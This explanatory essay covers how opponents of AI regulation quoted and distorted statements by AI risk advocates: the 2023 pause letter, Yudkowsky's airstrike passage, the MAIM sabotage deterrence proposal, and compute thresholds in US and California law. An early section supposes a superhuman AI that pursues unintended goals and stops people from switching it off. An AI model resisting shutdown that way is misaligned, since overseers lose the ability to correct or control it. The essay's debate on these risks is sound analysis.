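# How Opponents Have Used Provocative Statements and Drastic Proposals by AI Risk Advocates

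## What is a provocative statement or maximalist proposal, and who uses it against whom?

AI risk advocates are people and groups who campaign to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophes, including human extinction. Some of them have made provocative statements, which are public claims that much of their audience finds shocking, whatever their merits. Some have also made maximalist proposals, which are policies near the most restrictive end of the debate, such as a worldwide halt to AI development or prison terms for training a powerful model without a licence. Opponents of AI regulation have repeated these statements and proposals, sometimes word for word and sometimes in versions the advocates do not accept as accurate.

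Critics can describe even a fairly mild demand as a broader one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute added that this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general". The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the letter online with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun's first reaction was that "calling for a delay in research and development" smacked of obscurantism.

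LeCun's description of the proposal left out its limit to models beyond GPT-4. This is a modest distortion, since most people would count training a larger model as research and development, and Ng had summarised the proposal correctly just before LeCun spoke. But LeCun went on to say that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and not research, and that he was open to regulating products. By his own account, then, he was objecting to something other than what the institute had asked for.

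### The technology and the worry

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that multiplies and adds them. The open-source developer Jeremy Howard describes how training works in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). The weights start random. The developer feeds in text, converted to numbers, and the program computes an output, usually a guess at the next word. The training software compares the guess with the real next word and shifts the weights slightly, so that the guess would have been closer. After a vast number of repetitions, the guesses become good enough to be useful.

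A training run is all the computation used to train a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers treat this total as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. Many proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. They usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

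The advocates' worry starts from the fact that nobody programs a model's behaviour line by line. Developers can test what a model does, but they cannot tell from its billions of weights what it will do in a new situation. If training produced a system far better than people at planning, science and persuasion, and that system pursued a goal its makers had not intended, it could do enormous damage along the way, even without hating anyone. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it succeeded, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

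Sceptics deny several of these steps. LeCun argued that humans have a drive to dominate because they are a social species, and that machines whose objectives people design will not have one. He also thought that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would very likely be able to give it good objectives. In 2023, Ng put artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) perhaps 30 to 50 years away, and doubted that a six-month pause at the start of that period would help. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the whole idea a category error, arguing that software is not alive and so wants nothing.

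Andreessen's argument seems the weakest of the three, since a chess program also wants nothing and still wins. LeCun's addresses the central question, whether designers can choose a system's objectives when training only pushes outputs towards targets.

People often summarize their view of AI risk with a single number, P(doom), which is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number is less exact than it looks because it seldom comes with a date, speakers disagree about which disasters count, and some assume that development continues at full speed while others allow for the chance that governments step in. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people whose P(doom) is high.

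The two sides also disagree about open weights. A model has open weights, or is loosely called open source, when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Howard points out that publication is irreversible in practice, because no technical means exists to stop people from copying the weights or fine-tuning them, which means training the model further. His example is a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that was fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time and no longer followed Beijing's line on Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang. Many advocates consider this dangerous because safeguards can be removed as easily as censorship, while open-source developers see a freedom worth defending.

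### The advocates and what they ask for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent most of its history on technical research and now campaigns for an international halt. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, lobbies governments and gathers signatures. The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 open letter acknowledging the risk of extinction. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, that letter was meant to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a specific policy. The Center for AI Policy was a Washington group that drafted model legislation with licences for frontier models. PauseAI is an international network of volunteers and organisers who want a treaty against building the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco area, demands a permanent ban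 and has used civil disobedience to press for it.

Their demands vary widely. The 2023 pause was to last at least six months. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for all large training runs to be shut down, with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries".

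Yudkowsky's proposal is clearly maximalist, and the prohibition proposed in 2025 probably is too. But a very restrictive policy isn't necessarily a fringe position. Almost 65,000 people signed the call for the prohibition, including eight Nobel laureates, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

### The opponents and their motives

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has become one of the main funders of political opposition to AI regulation. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political funds. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the network would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc,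 began as an online movement for the fastest possible AI development and later became a political current. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, a hostile source, defines accelerationists as people who think faster technological progress is nearly always better and regulation therefore nearly always bad. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) referred to President Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine".

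The investor David Sacks made the argument from inside government as the White House's AI and crypto "czar". He had left that post by June 2026, but three months later CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him as saying that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". The other main opponents in the disputes since 2023 are open-source developers such as Howard and sceptical researchers such as LeCun and Ng.

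These opponents want different things. Andreessen Horowitz has money at stake. It backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, which cited The Information. Sacks talks mostly about China. He warned that overregulation could erase the United States' lead of only six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Howard objected that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would block all large open-source models if read broadly, while rules on releasing weights hardly affect companies that keep theirs private. Some opponents of a pause share the advocates' goal. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a pause would send alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, into a "winter" of untested speculation.

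Andreessen has his own theory of motives, borrowed from economists' writing on Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe that a thing is dangerous, "Bootleggers" profit when the state restricts it, and the Bootleggers usually win. In AI, he says the Bootleggers are the chief executives who would welcome a government-protected cartel. He also includes safety researchers because, he argues, they are paid to be worried. By that standard, Andreessen is hardly disinterested either, as an investor with dozens of AI holdings, so both sides' arguments have to be judged on their merits.

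### Four uses of a statement

Opponents use advocates' words in four distinct ways, and how far an advocate is responsible for the damage depends on which one it is.

In accurate quotation, the opponent reports what the advocate said, verbatim or in a fair summary, and attacks that. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, for example, Ng described the proposal for a six-month pause on work beyond GPT-4, then called its premises sensationalistic and the pause unworkable. Any readers he persuaded were rejecting the real proposal.

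An opponent can quote an advocate's exact words but leave out the conditions that limited them. The Future of Life Institute wrote that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Quoting only those words hides that the Institute proposed this only if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause by themselves, and only for models beyond GPT-4. Yudkowsky's 2023 sentence about destroying a "rogue datacenter by airstrike" can be quoted in the same way, because "rogue" refers back to an international agreement that the quotation would omit. Every quotation leaves something out, but the omission matters if a reader who saw the missing words would judge the proposal differently.

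A false paraphrase replaces the advocate's claim with a different one in the opponent's own words. LeCun's "delay in research and development" is a loose paraphrase rather than a false one. Later in the same conversation, when an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he argued against a ban on "all of AI research". If that was meant to describe the letter, it was plainly false, and the institute had already publicly denied wanting such a ban. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Bengio's research institute, Mila, also noted that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI development.

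Finally, opponents attribute one person's view to a whole movement. Andreessen wrote that AI's "Baptists" argue for restrictions ranging from a ban on development up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". The word "ranging" implies that their views differ, but a paragraph later he described "these Baptists' position" as already calling for physical violence. In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen had presented Yudkowsky as typical of AI's critics, when he is about as extreme as they get.

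Fortune (2025) reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had catalogued hundreds of groups favouring strict regulation or even a moratorium. Those are very different policies, and giving all the groups a single name makes each of them answerable for the most extreme proposal.

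The categories can overlap. Andreessen's phrase "nuclear war" is also a doubtful paraphrase, since Yudkowsky wrote of accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange and did not advocate one.

### Two questions about cause

How fairly opponents quoted advocates is a separate question from whether the statements had any effect. Did provocative statements and maximalist proposals strengthen opposition to AI regulation? And did they win attention, and perhaps policy, that advocates would not otherwise have gotten?

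Political scientists and sociologists use three terms for the effects of such statements. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderate wing. It can be positive, if moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if dislike of the radicals spreads to the rest of the movement. Researchers have found both in experiments on other movements. Agenda-setting means getting the public and officials to treat an issue as needing a decision, whatever they decide. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without being treated as extreme. These effects can occur separately, so a statement could put AI on the agenda without moving the window, or widen the window while making the person who made it unpopular.

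So a rise in attention does not show whether opposition rose, or vice versa. Both may have risen after Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In the discussion under a copy of it, one reader reported that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another, a potential ally, was alarmed that a prominent member of the community was calling for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

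Frequent quotation by opponents does not show that a statement did harm. Sacks would have had reason to fight regulation because of his concern about China, and Andreessen because of his investments, even if Yudkowsky had written nothing. Such opponents can use a shocking statement to argue their case, and any harm comes from the effect on people it persuades.

Both camps also have reasons to overstate what the statements achieved. Ng complained that "AI doomsayers" had captured the popular imagination, and Sacks's theory depends on the advocates having caused public distrust. The Future of Life Institute said its letter had drawn intense media coverage and added to the momentum for action. As evidence, it noted that in the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But the centre's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed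 the letter, so the request may show only that the same people were involved in both efforts. UNESCO's call that week for governments to adopt a global framework on AI ethics is somewhat better evidence, because the institute says UNESCO used the letter to press its member states. Still, UNESCO might have made the call without the letter.

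## What did the 2023 airstrike passage say, and how did opponents use it?

Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* appeared in Time magazine on 29 March 2023. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, although he considered a six-month pause better than none. Much of the article argues that nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI safely. But in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira says people remember only one quote from it, about airstrikes on data centers. Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates, is on Yudkowsky's side of the argument and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%. The quote ends a paragraph of policy proposals and is hard to judge without the rest of that paragraph.

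### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky believed that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than people under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs that would bind governments and armies as well as companies. He might have exempted systems trained only to solve biology problems, and not on internet text, but he would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters. He also wanted to shut down the existing large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training.

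He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and he wanted it lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient. If researchers learned to train an equally capable model with half the computation, a fixed ceiling might no longer stop them, so the ceiling would have to halve too. Lowering it would also affect more people over time, since smaller and cheaper clusters would exceed it.

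To keep the banned work from moving abroad, states would make immediate multinational agreements and track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The country Yudkowsky described had never joined the agreement, although the word "rogue" suggests a government that signed it and then cheated. An opponent who quotes only the last few words leaves out the agreement between states, which makes the proposal look more like law enforcement, and the fact that the target country was outside it, which makes the proposal look less like law enforcement.

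In the article's next, harsher paragraph, Yudkowsky called on governments to say openly that preventing human extinction from AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

That ranking follows from his premise, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and he expected superintelligence to leave none. At lower probabilities of extinction, the case for a strike depends on the numbers, at least on a crude count of lives. If, for illustration, bombing a data center had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be 5% of humanity. The strike would then make sense only if leaving the data center alone had more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. Somebody who puts the overall risk at 1% will find the policy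 reckless. Even somebody who puts it at 50% might think the risk from one particular foreign data center is far lower, and intelligence agencies make mistakes about what is inside a building.

### The clarifications

Critics quickly accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and he answered on Twitter over the next two days. On 30 March he argued that politics rests on force. He said that people who defy a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He thought writers should admit such consequences, and he complained that self-described libertarians were punishing him for doing so. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he considered local rules against new housing wrong but did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them.

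On 31 March he denied having proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and said the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. Under his proposal, the allies would attack with conventional weapons, and any nuclear exchange would begin with the other side's retaliation. For example, he said that if Britain, the United States and China believed large training runs might kill everyone, they should tell Russia well in advance that they would destroy a large GPU cluster there, even if Russia threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. He blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about such commitments.

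Most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he conceded to his critics that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

After these replies, nobody could fairly say that Yudkowsky wanted private attacks or a nuclear first strike. The article had addressed governments throughout, so it was already clear that he was not calling for private attacks. His position on a first strike was less clear than he believed, because the sentence about running "some risk of nuclear exchange" does not specify who would fire first, and a hurried reader could take it either way.

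### Headlines, and a joke at the White House

One of the worst misreports came from Vice, a news outlet with no evident stake in AI companies. Its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is harsh but roughly defensible, since Yudkowsky did rank the two dangers that way. But the article wrongly says that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, and that he thought the great powers should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange. It also quotes the passage correctly, including the words about a country outside the agreement, so an attentive reader could have caught the errors.

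Vice's main objection was that the relevant countries were the United States and China, and it was hard to imagine either responding to an airstrike on its own soil with anything less than full military force. This is a serious objection to what Yudkowsky actually proposed, and it does not depend on the error.

Futurism's report was more accurate. It quoted the condition about a country outside the agreement and ended by suggesting that Yudkowsky's view might be "worth a listen". But it also said he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used and that could cover sabotage by individuals. Another error worked in his favor: it introduced the airstrikes as the penalty for anyone who violated the future restrictions, which made the plan sound more like ordinary treaty enforcement than it was. Business Insider led with the words "shut it all down", a fair summary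 of his article.

On 30 March, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised the article at a White House press briefing. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he began with the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had released the previous October. Doocy then cited an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", and Jean-Pierre answered that a comprehensive process was in place.

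Doocy quoted accurately and did not mention airstrikes in the exchange. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* included more of the argument, including the demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a robot apocalypse. People at the briefing laughed at the prediction of extinction. The charge of violence was spreading separately on Twitter.

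### Investors, engineers and accelerationists

Shapira remembers Andreessen and others tweeting in 2023 that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. Shapira was speaking from memory three years later, so the wording of the tweets is uncertain, but Andreessen made much the same charge in the line about airstrikes and nuclear war in his essay of 6 June 2023.

Andreessen's essay links to his sources for this line, which are the Time article and a post on the blog MishTalk about "lunatics" willing to risk a global nuclear war. MishTalk's wording is abusive, but it includes the verb "risk". Andreessen dropped that verb, which makes the nuclear half of his line false. The half about airstrikes is true of Yudkowsky but leaves out his conditions, and only the word "military" suggests that states would do the bombing. Andreessen added that the believers' stance might require "large amounts of physical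 violence and death", again without mentioning a treaty.

Andreessen seems to have been writing partly for legislators. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). A congressional aide who had never heard of Yudkowsky could read a line about bombing data centers and become suspicious of a request for licensing or testing as well.

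The engineer Vivek Haldar also leaves out the agreement between states in his undated essay *AI doomers will doom us*. He wrote that Yudkowsky "blithely advocates airstriking datacenters" that might be training a dangerous system, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange, and called this "batshit crazy". Haldar was right about the nuclear risk, which Vice got wrong. But "blithely" is unfair, because Yudkowsky described the plan as a horrible last resort. Haldar also opens by saying that the "AI doomers" want to start blowing things up, which attributes one man's proposal to everyone who shares his worry.

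Haldar's better argument concerns the earlier steps of the plan. He argued that enforcing a worldwide ceiling would mean inspecting every data center, and that because people can also train models on ordinary processors, the authorities would end up policing all computation. They would need watchdogs at chip factories and would monitor large draws of electricity. He probably exaggerated, because Yudkowsky was writing about large clusters, which would not necessarily require surveillance of every computer. But a ceiling that keeps falling would bring more computers under surveillance, as Haldar feared. Few of the people who quoted the airstrike line raised this objection, although inspections would affect far more people than bombing would.

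Accelerationist opponents sometimes described the substance of the proposal accurately. In an early online discussion of the article, one critic warned of "GPU imperialism" and thought similar views were probably mainstream within e/acc. The phrase is hostile, but it describes what Yudkowsky himself called extraordinary, a group of states imposing limits on others that had never agreed to them.

The line was still circulating in 2026. In January, Andreessen Horowitz re-released a podcast from June 2023 in which Andreessen defended the essay, and the episode notes, a16z (2023), link to it. In April, a website published a summary of the essay that described the AI safety movement as an "apocalypse cult" with "extreme beliefs about airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war". Andreessen had placed these beliefs at the far end of a range, but the summary attributed them to the whole movement.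 A reader's comment at the newsletter Human Progress was more careful, attributing to Yudkowsky himself the view that "nations should be willing to bomb datacenters", though it left out the international agreement that the strikes would enforce.

### Is the passage ordinary treaty enforcement?

In April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many opponents again claimed that the Time article had called for violence. Within days Shapira invited John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked with Microsoft and Google, to debate the claim.

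Shapira compared a policy to a tree of possibilities. On the main branch, the major AI powers sign a treaty, nobody dares to build a forbidden data center, and no one gets hurt. Bombing happens on one unfortunate branch, where somebody breaks the rules and will not stop. He argued that every serious law has such a branch, and that people do not call a border security proposal a call for violence just because a guard may have to shoot. He also defended naming airstrikes, arguing that if Yudkowsky had written only of "deterrence", governments might have settled on sanctions costing a violator a billion dollars a year, which a country hoping to get rich from superintelligence would happily pay.

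Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating the article, because Shapira kept describing a country that violated the treaty, while Yudkowsky had written about a country outside it. The passage made no exception for allies, states that had declined to join, or civilians who work in data centers. If France stayed out and built a large cluster near Paris, the text would seem to permit bombing it even if the chips were streaming video games.

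Yudkowsky's wording allows even that last example, absurd as it sounds, because the trigger is a country "building a GPU cluster", whatever the cluster is for. His clarification narrowed this to a data center that might kill everyone on Earth. Alioto did add the claim that a single member of the coalition could decide on a strike alone. The article leaves open who would decide.

Shapira partly conceded, agreeing that if only the United States and China signed, and then bombed data centers in France or Russia, it would not be much of an international treaty and could be called lawless by international standards. He said it would be valid to criticize Yudkowsky for not requiring many countries to sign.

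Alioto's other argument was weaker. He said he would not have objected if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of "airstrike", even though he would have understood military intervention as one of the options, so his objection was to the wording. His definition of violent rhetoric was also very broad. When Shapira asked whether it covered a rule letting guards shoot intruders at critical infrastructure, Alioto said it did, though he considered the rule justified. The definition would also cover most defence treaties, so meeting it does not mean Yudkowsky did anything unusual. Alioto did not use it to blame Yudkowsky for the attack on Altman's home. He said repeatedly that Yudkowsky had not called for lawless violence and was not responsible for other people's crimes.

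Any treaty rests on force, but that does not make this passage ordinary. Yudkowsky himself rejected that defence on 31 March, when he wrote that the article did not propose "totally conventional normal means". He thought a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible, so the coalition had to be willing to act against a state like Russia if it refused.

At Osirak, a state bombed a facility because of what it might later produce, but that does not make such bombing lawful or normal. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel, the attacker, had not. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal extended to countries that did. He argued that without the raid Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait. Historians dispute this, and some think the raid drove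 Iraq into a larger secret programme.

The fairest short description is probably that Yudkowsky wanted a coalition of states to threaten preventive strikes on data centers in countries that had not joined the ban, and to carry them out if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. That description would have given opponents plenty to criticize. "Call for violence" is accurate in the sense that any argument for preventive war is a call for violence, but many readers will take the phrase to mean that he encouraged people to commit crimes, which he did not.

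### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Two years later, another proposal involving attacks on data centers met a different reception. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everybody, so rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state expects this, none should try.

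The sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to physical attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney states the argument that countries will forcibly stop their rivals with cyberattacks on data centers or "even kinetic strikes" (physical attacks) on computing and energy infrastructure. None of this requires the target to have signed a treaty, or even requires one to exist. On that point the paper goes at least as far as Yudkowsky did, since each state judges for itself when a rival has become a threat.

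Yet the national-security outlet Lawfare introduced MAIM as a "provocative new concept" and interviewed Hendrycks about it respectfully. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presented the paper to policymakers as the "most implementable" approach. Critics mostly asked whether the deterrence would work, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them in September with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A few readers did see violence in MAIM, including the LessWrong user Mr Beastly, who asked whether it wasn't simply a violent "Hot War". But opponents don't seem to have used the paper routinely against the AI safety movement, as they had the Time article.

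Some of the difference is in the language, since Yudkowsky wrote in imperatives while the three authors mostly wrote about what states would do. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version posted online, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", and readers are less likely to be outraged by a forecast than by a demand. The three authors also supplied detail that Yudkowsky had left out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack would be less likely to grow into a wider war. That last measure partly addresses Alioto's worry about civilians.

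The authors and their audience probably mattered too. Opponents would have difficulty portraying a former head of Google and the founder of an AI company as enemies of technology, and people who work on national security are used to discussing force. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant who worked in Washington policy said that the gaffe in those circles would be to call something a major threat and then rule out military action against it.

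But the policy had also changed, and this may explain more than the wording does. Yudkowsky wanted American companies to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismissed a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan", and made competition with rivals one of the three parts of their strategy. An investor who mainly wanted American laboratories left free to build had much less to fear from their strategy. Since language, authors, audience and policy all changed together, the comparison cannot show how people would have received the Time article if Yudkowsky had phrased it more gently.

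The milder presentation also depends on less drastic sabotage continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits Hendrycks and his co-authors with presenting physical attacks as a last resort, but warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference. Deterrence would then rest solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

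## Why were limits on computing power called a ban on mathematics?

Yudkowsky proposed a limit on computing power that would be lowered over time. This was an extreme version of an idea that governments have used in much milder forms, sometimes only to decide which companies must file a report. Opponents described even the reporting rules as a step towards banning mathematics. The phrase is partly literal, because training consists of multiplications and additions, so a rule that applies above a certain number of operations applies above a certain amount of arithmetic.

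### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the computation in a language model's training run with a short formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For every token, the program multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller groups of operations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers count only the parameters used.

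OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23, operations. Meta trained Llama 2 70B (70 billion parameters) on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters) on about 15.6 trillion in 2024.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
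|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

A few early proposals set the threshold near 10^23, which would have covered a model from 2020. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10^25. Most American rules use 10^26, more than twice the figure for the largest of these three models. People therefore need to know a law's threshold before they can judge whether its limit on computing power should worry them.

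### Why count operations at all?

Regulators wanted some duties to begin before training, when there is no model to test. Developers already know roughly how much computing power they will use, because it is a large part of their budget. A threshold as high as 10^26 operations also exempts almost everyone, including university laboratories.

The objections are serious, though, because computation measures what goes into a model and only loosely predicts what the model can do. A fairly small model trained on virus genomes might help a terrorist more than a much larger one trained on novels. Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as methods improve, which is why Yudkowsky wanted his ceiling to keep falling. If the computation needed for a given model halved every year, one that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. California's legislators acknowledged the weakness of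 computing thresholds in the findings of a 2025 law, SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

Another objection is that governments should punish harmful uses and leave development alone. The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview with Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, describes this as the firm's core principle. The approach works well for harms that users commit, since a court can punish a fraudster whatever software the fraudster used. It works less well if a developer could lose control of a model, or if the damage could be too large for anyone to compensate. People who accept the advocates' worry are therefore likely to find the objection much less persuasive than people who don't.

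### The slogan

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly addresses the point about virus genomes. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not require a licence or limit how much computing power companies could use.

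In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz released a podcast explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that the two had told Biden officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, might mean banning kinds of higher mathematics. By Andreessen's account, the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, and would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He said he could not tolerate linear algebra becoming a state secret. Hetzner headed the passage with the claim that AI regulation could ban entire fields of higher math.

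Andreessen said he was quoting the officials verbatim, but he is the article's only source for the quotation. If an official did say this, he had reason to be alarmed, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. But the remark was about what a government could do, and the 2023 order did not classify any research. The slogan here came from a threat that Andreessen attributed to the government, not from AI risk advocates, so gentler language from Yudkowsky or anyone else in the movement would not have prevented it.

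A more careful version appeared that December in a commentary in Fortune (2024). It listed "attempting to regulate math" and backdoors in encryption as policies that had failed every time governments tried them, but said that export restrictions on computer chips had probably done some good. A threshold of 10^26 is hard to place in that scheme because it counts arithmetic operations, but only people with enormous quantities of chips can cross it.

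### The precedent of encryption

The comparison with encryption was apt because the government really had restricted the publication of mathematics in that case. In the early 1990s, American export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, learned that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000. A few months later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government room to regulate it for a strong enough reason.

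"Code is speech" had legal force because a person could break the export rules by posting a program online. Biden's order still let anyone publish any algorithm, and it placed duties on companies that spent huge sums running one. The legal argument applies much better to a law against publishing a model's weights. It would also have applied to classifying linear algebra, but nobody attempted that.

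### What SB 1047 would have done

California's SB 1047 went further than Biden's order and was directly linked to the advocates, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of its three sponsors. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in early 2024. By June it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, according to a staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text set a cost threshold of more than $10 million for fine-tuning, as ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows.

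The dollar condition would have mattered more over time. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so the bill would apply. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would not apply.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, include a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious felony if a person did it. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72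 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were. The state could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

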